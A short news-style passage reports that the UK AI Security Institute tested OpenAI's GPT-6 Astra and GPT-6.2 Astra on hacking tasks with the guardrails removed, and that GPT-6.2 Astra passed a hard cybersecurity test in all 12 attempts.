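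The gap was temporary. Help Net Security reports that AISI was among the outside testers of the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. In December, AISI published hacking tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, from which OpenAI had removed the public versions' guardrails. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Even with that access, AISI called the results a minimum and said the models can probably do more.
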